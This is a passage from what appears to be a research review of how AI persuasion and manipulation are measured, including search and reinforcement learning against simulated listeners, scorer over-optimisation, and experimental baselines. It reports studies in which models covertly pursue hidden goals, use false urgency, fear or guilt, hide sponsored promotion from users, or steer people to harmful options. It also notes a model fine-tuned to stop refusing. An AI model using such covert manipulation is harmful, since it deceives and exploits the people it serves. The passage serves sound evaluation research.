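The most successful strategy, instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing it to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasion to information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

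The search also favoured replies with more claims, but this seems to explain only a small part of its success. It added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Either the claims in the winning replies were unusually effective, or the reward model's scores reflected something besides the number of claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web access to rate the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. The search lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for the open models, while any fall for the frontier models was too small to distinguish from chance. The prompt for facts and evidence lowered accuracy more. When GPT-4o's March 2025 version followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared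 with 78% under the other strategies. A shop that scores its search only on sales may therefore get less accurate replies, even if nobody asks for false claims.

### Training against a simulated listener

Best-of-k can choose only among replies that the model already produces. It can make a reply at most k times as likely, so a reply that the model gives once in a million conversations remains rare even with 1,000 candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A program generates replies, scores them, adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, and repeats this many times. People cannot supply that many scores, so a second language model often takes the listener's role.

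In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to change the stance of a larger one on debate topics. The persuader's reward was the value of the listener's final stance minus the value of the stance the listener would have held without any message. After training, the small model persuaded about as well as much larger ones, including when other models played the listener.

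Cheng and You also had 45 people read 149 transcripts. These readers found the listener's changes of mind mostly reasonable in direction and size. But the persuader in those transcripts was DeepSeek-R1, an off-the-shelf model. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works on this particular listener, so the trained persuader may use arguments that the 45 people never saw and that a real person would respond to differently.

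Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, gave their simulated listeners more psychology. Each has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure, and rules that make it more stubborn if the persuader repeats itself. After every turn, the program puts three yes-or-no questions to a temporary copy of the listener, for example whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. It reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model. If B is the average of P(yes) − P(no) over the three questions, the persuader's reward for turn t is

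(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁)/2.

The persuader learns which turns helped, not just whether the whole conversation succeeded. In 120 test scenarios, the listener fully accepted this persuader's proposal 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained only on final outcomes. The best of five untrained models, a group that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, achieved 25.8%.

Liu and colleagues point out that a persuader rewarded only for the listener's feelings could keep improving them without ever asking for a decision. They therefore add 3 points if the listener accepts and subtract 1 if it is still undecided at the end. With the weight they chose, improved feelings can add at most half a point over a whole conversation, which is not enough to offset the point lost for leaving the listener undecided.

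A language model playing the listener may still be a poor guide to how people respond. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade people, who reported their belief after each message. About half the participants barely changed their beliefs. The others shifted substantially in the first few turns and then drifted partly back. Language models that were only told to play the listener did not reproduce these patterns and were too easily swayed by a deliberately naive persuader. Changing the simulated listener also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders.

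Moore and colleagues built a better simulated listener by giving it an explicit network of related beliefs, which it updates after each argument. Another language model rated its behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for ordinary simulated listeners, but this judge may have missed differences that matter for persuasion. A search depends on ρ, the correlation between how much each reply moves the simulated listener and how much it moves people, and ρ can be low even when the listener sounds human.

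Records of real conversations can help to check a scorer. Moore and colleagues start their simulated listener from a real participant's beliefs and compare its final beliefs with the final beliefs of people who started from similar ones. Using such records to score a new candidate is harder. If a shop replays an old chat and replaces the assistant's third message, the customer's next message may no longer make sense, and nobody knows whether that customer would still have bought. A reward model such as Hackenburg and colleagues' predicts the missing outcome, most reliably for candidates that resemble the replies in the records.

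Persuaders trained in these ways have had mixed success with people. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) describes a price-negotiation agent trained by reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward. Its developers report that the improvements carried over to real customers in a live test.

By contrast, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found no benefit from a related method, preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments to favour the one that had persuaded people more. They tested their models' texts on 835 people. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the previous stage, and preference optimisation then added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse: imitation added almost nothing and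 selection helped. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations, while Dalmiere and colleagues used single texts and had first trained their model on conspiracy theories to stop it refusing.

### When the scorer is wrong

The formula ρσmₖ assumes that a scorer judges extreme replies as well as ordinary ones. But a search selects for high scores, and a reply can score high either because it is persuasive or because the scorer overrates it. As the search grows, it finds more overrated replies, a problem called over-optimisation. Moore and colleagues compare reliance on an unfaithful listener to reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring.

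Suppose the shop's reward model has learned that replies with more facts sell more warranties, which is true of ordinary replies. One candidate in 500 is a wall of thirty repair statistics. The reward model gives it the highest score of all, but most users stop reading and only 20% buy. For every other reply, the scorer works as before, with an average purchase rate of 31%, σ = 9 points and ρ = 0.3. The invented results of the search are then:

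| Candidates | Chance that one is a wall of statistics | Expected sales if the scorer had no such flaw | Expected sales with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| 100 | 18% | 37.8% | 34.5% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 39.8% | 22.7% |

With 1,000 candidates, the search does worse than sending a reply at random. Predicted sales would keep rising as the number of candidates grew, so the shop would not notice the problem until it looked at actual purchases. Testing the scorer on 200 ordinary replies probably wouldn't reveal it either, because there is only a 33% chance that any of them would be a wall of statistics. Reinforcement learning is more exposed to this kind of error than best-of-k, since it can turn a fault that affects one reply in 500 into the model's usual way of answering.

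A scorer can also mislead when its errors are random, as likely to raise a score as to lower it. The reply with the highest score is more likely than the others to have had its score raised by error, because such an error helps a reply to rank first. On average, its score will therefore overstate its effect, a bias that economists call the winner's curse.

In the invented shop, the reward model predicts that 58% of users who see the top candidate will buy the warranty. The researcher shows this reply to 1,000 new users, and 52% of them buy it, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 55%. The prediction was too high, but the search still found a reply that sells far better than the average one.

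If each score is the true purchase rate plus independent noise, a researcher can estimate how much of the winner's lead will survive. Let μ be the average purchase rate and S the winner's score. The expected true rate is

μ + ρ²(S − μ).

With μ = 31% and S = 58%, the expected rate is 52% for a scorer with ρ = 0.88, in line with the measurement, but only 33% for a scorer with ρ = 0.3. A developer who knows ρ can correct the scores for this bias. The correction does not change the order of the candidates, so it does not help with over-optimisation, where the order is wrong.

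The winner's curse also applies when people are the scorers, because the highest of several measured purchase rates is partly due to luck. Choosing the reply with one group of users and measuring its purchase rate with another avoids this bias.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar precaution to estimate the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. They trained a program to predict attitude change from these features and had it predict each conversation's effect without using that conversation's own result. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the observed effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conversations. Among participants who had initially disagreed with the proposal, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. Because they chose the 500 by their predictions and not by their results, the selection did not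 favour conversations whose results were high by luck.

### What the winning reply shows

Testing the search's top candidate on new users gives a lower bound on how persuasive the best available reply is. If 52% of those users buy after reading the candidate, the best reply would get at least about 52% to buy. The search gives no upper bound. Even with a perfect scorer, the best of 20 draws has a 36% chance of falling outside the model's top 5%, and the researcher doesn't know how persuasive the missed replies are. A larger search, a better scorer or another prompt might find one that gets 60% to buy.

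The bound can show that the assistant's actual reply, at 40%, fell about 12 points short of another reply the model could have produced. A shop accused of using the hardest sell possible could offer that as a defence. But no search can prove the accusation, because failing to find a stronger reply doesn't show that none exists.

The 12-point gap also does not show that the assistant held back. An assistant that draws one reply, without a scorer to identify which possible reply would sell best, cannot deliberately choose a milder one on that basis. The gap is better evidence of restraint if the shop had a scorer and decided not to use it.

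If the researcher found the most persuasive reply by telling the model to sell by any means, the bound applies to the model under that instruction. Whether the shop's assistant could have sent the same reply depends on how probable that reply is under the shop's prompt.

Finally, the most persuasive reply isn't necessarily the most manipulative, since a reply can also persuade by giving a person a good reason. The political experiments suggest that a more manipulative reply isn't always more persuasive. Prompts that asked for facts and evidence produced more persuasive replies than prompts that asked for stories or moral appeals. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B that it was free to make up evidence, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary prompt for facts.

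Persuasion by information may still be harmful. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, the models made an average of 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall. A participant with nine minutes to talk could hardly have checked them all. Making many plausible claims may exploit a lack of time and knowledge as effectively as an appeal to fear, whether or not the false claims helped persuade.

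A search for the most manipulative reply would have to score replies for manipulation, and sales are a poor substitute for that score. Suppose the warranty reply that sells the most explains that the policy covers accidental damage, which the free guarantee does not. It sells to 52% of users, and for three quarters of those buyers the cover is worth more than the £60 it costs. Another reply invents a deadline and sells to 44%, but the cover is worth the price to only a quarter of those buyers. A search scored on sales would choose the first reply, even though the second leads 33 in every 100 users to make a purchase that isn't worth it to them, compared with 13 for the first.

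## Comparison conditions in experiments with people

Whether a reply comes from a sample, a rewording or a search, somebody has to measure its effect on people, and the cost of doing so limits how many replies a study can compare. Suppose a researcher records opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, where answers have a standard deviation of σ = 25 points, and wants to detect a difference of δ = 2 points between a reply and a control. Each group then needs

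n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ²/δ²

people. Here z₁ = 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 2 × 2.8² × 625/4 = 2,450 people per group, so 20 replies and a control need 51,450. Detecting a difference of one point would take four times as many.

Even that total is optimistic, because it allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in every comparison. If none of the 20 replies had any effect, one would still appear to have an effect, on average. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the total to about 98,000 people. Comparing the replies with one another involves 190 pairs, so the same correction divides the 5% by 190 and raises the total to about 126,000.

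Asking people for their opinion before they read the reply, as well as after, reduces the number of people needed. If the two opinions have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance, and 18,500 people are enough for the original 20 replies and the control. This helps less with purchases, since nobody has bought the warranty before reading the reply. Researchers can also use each person several times. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), 120 people each completed twelve tasks, and the order of the conditions varied from person to person. But someone who notices a sales trick in one reply may read the next more warily.

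Most experiments therefore compare only a few conditions. A condition is usually a prompt and not a fixed reply, so its participants all have different conversations. What the measured effect means depends on the baseline. In the warranty example, 40% of users buy after the assistant's reply, and these invented figures show how much the effect of that reply can vary:

| Baseline | Share who buy | Effect of the reply | What the effect measures |
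|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 20% | 20 points | Everything the reply does |
| A chat about something else | 21% | 19 points | What the reply adds to talking with an assistant |
| A leaflet with six reasons to buy | 36% | 4 points | The assistant's advantage over one-sided text |
| The same assistant, asked for neutral advice | 22% | 18 points | The effect of the shop's instruction to sell |
| The same facts without urgency | 31% | 9 points | The effect of urgent wording |

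### One-sided cards

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline much like the leaflet. Its nine experiments, run for Google DeepMind, involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements, and gave a first opinion from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over six cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side.

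In half of these conversations, the model was prompted to pursue a hidden goal with particular manipulative techniques ("explicit steering"). In the other half, it was prompted with a hidden goal but no techniques, and was instructed not to invent information or deceive ("non-explicit steering").

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale (from 60 to 80, for example), and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the favoured side. They also recorded whether people would take a step that cost them no money, such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser, and whether they would commit some of their bonus payment. The table gives the odds ratios relative to the cards, with 95% intervals.

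| Topic and outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy: belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Public policy: belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Public policy: free step | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Public policy: money | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
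| Finance: belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance: free step | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance: money | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health: belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health: free step | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health: money | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

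The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not. In finance, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 316 people and did not strengthen those of 328, so the odds were 0.96. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 99 people and did not strengthen those of 489, so the odds were 0.20. The ratio of these odds is 4.76. Beliefs strengthened in 49% of people after the conversation and 17% after the cards, so this outcome was 2.9 times as common after the conversation, rather than 4.76 times.

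The results also depend heavily on the cards. Explicit steering strengthened beliefs in 56% of cases in public policy, 49% in finance and 59% in health, while the cards did so in 47%, 17% and 58%. The model's share was lowest in finance, but its odds ratio was by far the highest there, largely because the finance cards were weak. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between baselines may explain part of the pattern. They suggest that the health cards, presented as focus group reviews, may have appealed to people more than the analysts' views on the finance cards.

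The cards match the conversation in topic and direction of argument, but almost everything else differs, including the amount of information, the time people spend on it, the apparent source and the chance to ask questions. The odds ratios therefore support the conclusion that a conversation with this model, under these prompts, changed more minds about policies and funds than six one-sided cards did, but they do not show that manipulation was the reason. In finance, for instance, Akbulut and colleagues think the conversation may have helped people engage with technical details.

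They also report large differences between countries, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pool all three conditions, including the cards, so they show that people in India changed their beliefs or acted at different rates, but not that the model affected them differently.

### Counting manipulative replies

Comparing the two kinds of steering comes closer to isolating manipulation, because both groups talked to the same model while it pursued a hidden goal. The groups differed mainly in whether the model was instructed to use manipulative techniques. To check that the instruction worked, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model judge every reply in the policy conversations for eight "manipulative cues": appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about the user's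 surroundings, and sowing doubt about the user's perception. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

With explicit steering, more than three times as many replies contained a cue, but none of the four policy outcomes differed detectably between the two groups. Beliefs strengthened in 56% of cases with explicit steering and 55% without it. The 95% interval for that difference is about −4 to +6 points, so a modest effect is still possible. Across all three topics, explicit steering did detectably better on three of twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health.

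Individual cues had no consistent link with success either. People were less likely to change their beliefs or to act when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned other groups or sowed doubt about their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of tests. They also did not assign cues at random, so the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. In that case, the cues could have helped a little and still been correlated with failure.

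The cue rates depend on the judge's accuracy. On clear examples that experts had labelled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts who labelled a few of the hard cases agreed weakly with the judge (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and not at all with lay raters (−0.05), which suggests that people disagree about what counts as an appeal to fear.

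But false alarms probably do not explain the gap between 30.3% and 8.8%. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which the model only helped a user decide, and the judge flagged 1.9% of those replies. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, the judge would wrongly flag few ordinary replies, although it may make more mistakes on forceful but honest arguments.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes another judge with the same strengths and weaknesses. Its ratings of how far an assistant pursued a hidden incentive averaged 2.17 out of 5 in the manipulative conditions and 1.17 in the controls, so its average ratings distinguished the two groups. But its ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with human ratings, or about a third of their variance in common. Such a judge can show that one prompt produces more manipulative replies than another, but it is unreliable for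 deciding whether a single reply, such as the warranty reply, is manipulative.

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and explain that it counts every change of belief or behaviour after the conversation, whether persuasive or manipulative cues caused it. But they still use "manipulative efficacy" in a heading and on a chart. The label matters because Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation. A model could score highly by giving good reasons, and a reader who saw only the label "manipulative efficacy" would not know that.

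### A neutral chat and a slower AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used two kinds of baseline together. They ran 18,978 conversations, most of them about policies, with 6,923 people in the UK. People in the control condition chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. They also answered the same questions twice, but they did not discuss the policy. The difference from this control therefore measures the effect of the whole persuasive conversation, including both good and bad arguments.

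Measured this way, AI changed opinions by about 13.9 points, ordinary people recruited online by 4.7 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI models were told to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier political experiments. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The second baseline is human persuaders, who discuss the same policies as the AI with the same aim. Participants are not told whether their partner is a person. But people and AI differ in many ways at once, so Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make each more like the other.

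The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points, although the debaters' own 1.0-point improvement could have been due to chance.

They then slowed the AI down. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. A program can delay a message by any chosen time, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reset the requested length every day. If E is the debaters' average length, p the share of the sample already collected and M the AI's average so far, the next day's target was

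(E − pM)/(1 − p).

For example, if the goal is an average of 51 words and the first 40% of the sample averages 60, the target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words.

The slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message, and it no longer had a lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). It scored 4.2 points lower (2.8 to 5.5) than the same AI at full speed. The second comparison holds the model and its strategy constant, so it gives good evidence that the AI's advantage depends on writing more and faster. The constraint changed both message length and speed, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

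Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims explains the advantage. The constraint cut the number from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less.

One comparison fits this explanation badly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Although the messages were matched in length, the AI's conversations also had more turns (6.4, against 4.7). The debaters may have chosen better claims, or people may respond to something that a count of claims doesn't measure.

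The neutral chat matters most when results are reported as ratios. In a further experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is correct for the increases. But if people gave 30 pence after a neutral chat (an invented figure), the totals would be 51.3 and 36.6 pence. The AI would then have collected only 1.4 times as much as the canvassers, although the difference would still be 14.7 pence.

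Measuring how long an effect lasts also requires a control group, because opinions drift over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Adverts that campaigns already use

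A comparison with a neutral chat is a poor guide to whether AI makes politics more manipulative than it is now, because voters already see plenty of persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) therefore included real campaign material in one of two experiments, which together had 19,145 participants. Some people in that experiment watched a 30- to 60-second advert in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges, and others discussed the proposal with a chatbot. Compared with an unrelated video, the advert raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

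The advert and the chatbot argue for the same side of the same topic, but the advert is a short video, while the chatbot wrote about 600 words in a typed conversation. The result supports the conclusion that a campaign would change more minds per person reached by using the chatbot, if people were willing to talk to it, but it provides little evidence about the chatbot's methods.

Such a baseline can be fragile. The experiment should also have included an advert against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault meant that participants saw a blank page instead. Chen and colleagues borrowed the advert's effect from an earlier study, where it was 9.7 points. After they reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones, it fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead over the advert is 3.9 points without the reweighting and 7.7 points with it.

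The same experiment also ranked four models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both issues. GPT-4.1 was ahead of Grok 4 on immigration, by 19.0 points to 18.8, but behind it on the minimum wage, by 11.7 to 12.7. Each figure had a standard error of more than a point, so even with thousands of participants the experiment could not reliably rank the four models.

### Changing one instruction

For the warranty, the most relevant experiment is one in which people shop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books that each person saw as sponsored, and then promoted those books in different ways:

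| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Marking books as sponsored at random provides a baseline of 20% without a control group, because whatever book a person would have picked without promotion had a one-in-five chance of being sponsored. This holds even if everybody has strong tastes, since the marking does not depend on the books' quality or popularity. The warranty has no such baseline, because there is only one product and nobody can work out in advance how many people should want it.

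The search page and the chatbot that listed sponsored books first have different interfaces, and the 4.4-point difference between them could be chance. Telling that chatbot to persuade produced an increase of 34.4 points. The catalogue, the layout and the order of the books stayed the same, so the increase is the effect of the instruction to persuade. A critic of the shop would want the same comparison for the warranty.

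The comparisons with labels and with concealment need more care because the researchers tested those two conditions about two weeks after the first three, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The researchers had also planned for about 400 people per condition, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 points. The labels and warning lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. An ordinary 95% interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may still have protected a fair number of people.

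The researchers directly measured covertness, which is one of the elements that Carroll and colleagues found in definitions of manipulation. They asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. They scored accuracy as the share of the named books that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot noticed any. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but the share of sponsored books chosen was still double that expected by chance, and even fewer people noticed the bias.

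The researchers also tested whether people ended up with books they did not want, by offering each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no detectable difference between conditions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But misleading praise can also produce conviction, and a second offer gives some sign of this. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by 1.2 points on the search page and by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions, where roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds.

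### A neutral assistant

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Sabour, Liu and colleagues decided in advance which choices were bad for the participant in their study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). They gave 233 people invented situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might cost more than the budget allowed, or look cheap but require a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

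The neutral agent was instructed to give unbiased help for the user's benefit. The manipulative agent earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. All three used the same model, saw the same options and knew the participant's personality scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of the instructions.

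In financial decisions, 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent ended in a switch to a harmful option, compared with 28.3% with the neutral agent. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a gap of 26.5 points rather than 33.) In emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Unlike the other experiments, Sabour and colleagues' experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a hidden goal led people to options the researchers had designed to be worse for them, although the decisions were hypothetical.

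The list of strategies made no detectable difference, with 59.6% of financial cases ending in a harmful switch. This resembles Akbulut and colleagues' finding that explicit instructions to manipulate often added little. But each of the six groups had only about 39 people, who made three decisions each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

The neutral agent also advised people, so it is not a simple baseline. In the financial cases, 31.7% of people who talked to it switched to the good option, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative agent. The gap between the agents therefore includes the neutral agent's benefit as well as the manipulative agent's harm. Yet more than a quarter of the neutral agent's cases moved to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues suspect biases in the underlying model, but some people may have just changed their minds on a second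 look. A group that rated the options twice without a conversation would have helped to separate these possibilities.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a group that made their final decision without talking to a chatbot. Other participants first talked to either an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one, and the two chatbots differed only in their system prompts. Comparing the two chatbot groups gives the effect of the extra flattery, and comparing each with the group that had no conversation gives the effect of talking to that chatbot at all.

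Asking a model to be neutral may not be enough, because models tend to flatter by default. For its non-flattering chatbot, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) let the model answer without instructions about its stance, then used a second step to remove any remaining praise or agreement. The flattering chatbot's replies were not rewritten, so the groups also differ in anything else the rewriting changed, such as length or warmth. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting, which sends both versions through the same process, would reduce this problem.

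*When LLMs Manipulate* uses an even narrower control: neutral replies with comparable meaning, so that only the manipulative framing is supposed to change. One framing presents the reply as guidance from experts or officials. If no expert or official gave that guidance, the framing adds a false claim about the source, and the comparison measures more than wording.

The shop's critic faces the same choice. In the invented figures, 20% of users buy with no reply, 40% after the actual reply and 15% after a reply that mentions the laptop's free guarantee. If the neutral assistant mentions the guarantee, the gap between the two assistants is 25 points. The sales reply adds 20 of those points by encouraging users to buy, and the neutral assistant adds the other 5 by discouraging them. A study that compared only the two assistants would measure the 25-point gap but not how much each reply contributed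 to it.

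## Which claims a finite set of replies can support

The researcher could by now have 20 sampled replies, a rewording of the warranty reply without urgency, the best reply from a search, and a group of users who saw no reply. Whether this evidence shows that the warranty reply was manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation. Some definitions require one alternative reply, some require all of them, and some require none. This way of sorting definitions is not in the literature, so the scheme below is a proposal.

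### One reply, every reply or an average

If manipulation means exploiting a user when this was avoidable, one example is enough to prove the charge against the assistant. The example must be a less exploitative reply that would have served the user equally well, and it suffices however many other replies remain unexamined. The rewording without urgency is a natural candidate because most people would probably agree that it exploits the user less, although wording can itself carry information.

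The researcher must still show that the rewording served users as well as the original reply did. One measure is the share of users who made the choice that suited them, buying the warranty if it was worth more than £60 to them and declining it otherwise. If the true share is 70% after both replies (an invented figure), a test with about 1,300 users per version has an 80% chance of showing that the rewording is less than five percentage points worse. A researcher who tries many rewordings should also repeat the test with new users for the one that passes, since it may have passed by luck.

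Other definitions make a claim about every alternative. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's simpler definition, the assistant intended its reply only if it could expect no better result from any other. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no finite number of replies can confirm it. The best reply found, after which 52% of users buy, refutes the claim that no other reply would have sold more. It doesn't quite refute the claim that the assistant intended its reply, because the definition concerns what the assistant expected, not what users did.

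Adding replies to the set can therefore strengthen a critic's claim that a better reply was possible, but cannot weaken it. The opposite is true of the claim that no better reply was possible. Added replies can also raise the assistant's degree of blame, as the reply about the free guarantee did, but they cannot lower it.

Percentiles and averages hold only for a named proposal distribution, so the same warranty reply could be at the 85th percentile among the assistant's own replies and at the 55th among replies from rival shops' assistants.

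Finally, some definitions, such as the accounts of harm by Richens and colleagues and by Beckers and colleagues, compare the reply with a single default. One well-measured comparison is then enough, provided everyone accepts the default.

### Which replies were available

A better reply supports a charge of manipulation against the assistant or the shop only if it was available to the one being charged. The clearest case of an available reply is one that the assistant produced under the shop's prompt. A reply that appears only under different instructions was available to the shop, which wrote the instructions, but arguably not to the assistant. Similarly, if the shop never told the assistant about the laptop's free guarantee, the assistant could hardly have mentioned it, and the complaint should be against the shop.

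A shop can make its assistant send any text, including one an employee wrote, so nearly every honest reply was available to it in principle. In practice, the limit is what the shop could have been expected to find. A language model can produce a version without urgency in seconds, but it would be harsh to blame a shop for not finding a reply that emerged as the best of 10,000 after tests on half a million customers. A sensible standard might count a reply as available if the shop could have found it with ordinary care, though people will disagree about how much care is ordinary.

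The definition also has to state how much less exploitative the alternative must be, and no collection of replies can supply that number. Almost any sales reply could be slightly less pushy, if only by one adjective, so without a minimum difference almost every reply would be at fault.

Clearing a reply is harder than faulting it, because the researcher must show that no acceptable alternative exists. Suppose the researcher draws 300 more samples and none is both less exploitative than the actual reply and as good for the user. Replies that meet both conditions then probably make up less than about 1% of what the assistant says under this prompt. Even establishing this limit would require testing each of the 300 samples on about 1,300 users, or 390,000 people in all, and the result would apply only to this prompt.

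If a shop requires its assistant to choose among five approved texts about the warranty, the researcher can test every possible reply with 6,500 users, much as Zhu and colleagues could try all 120 orders of five documents. The results could clear the assistant of manipulation, though a critic could still ask why the shop approved those five texts.

### Why a ranking has no threshold

Suppose judges read two replies at a time and say which is more manipulative. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into a ranking, gives each reply i a score β_i. The chance that a judge picks reply i over reply j is

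P(i beats j) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_i − β_j))).

The Arena leaderboard, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, uses this model to score general ability. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of manipulation by chatbots, compared those scores with its own measurements.

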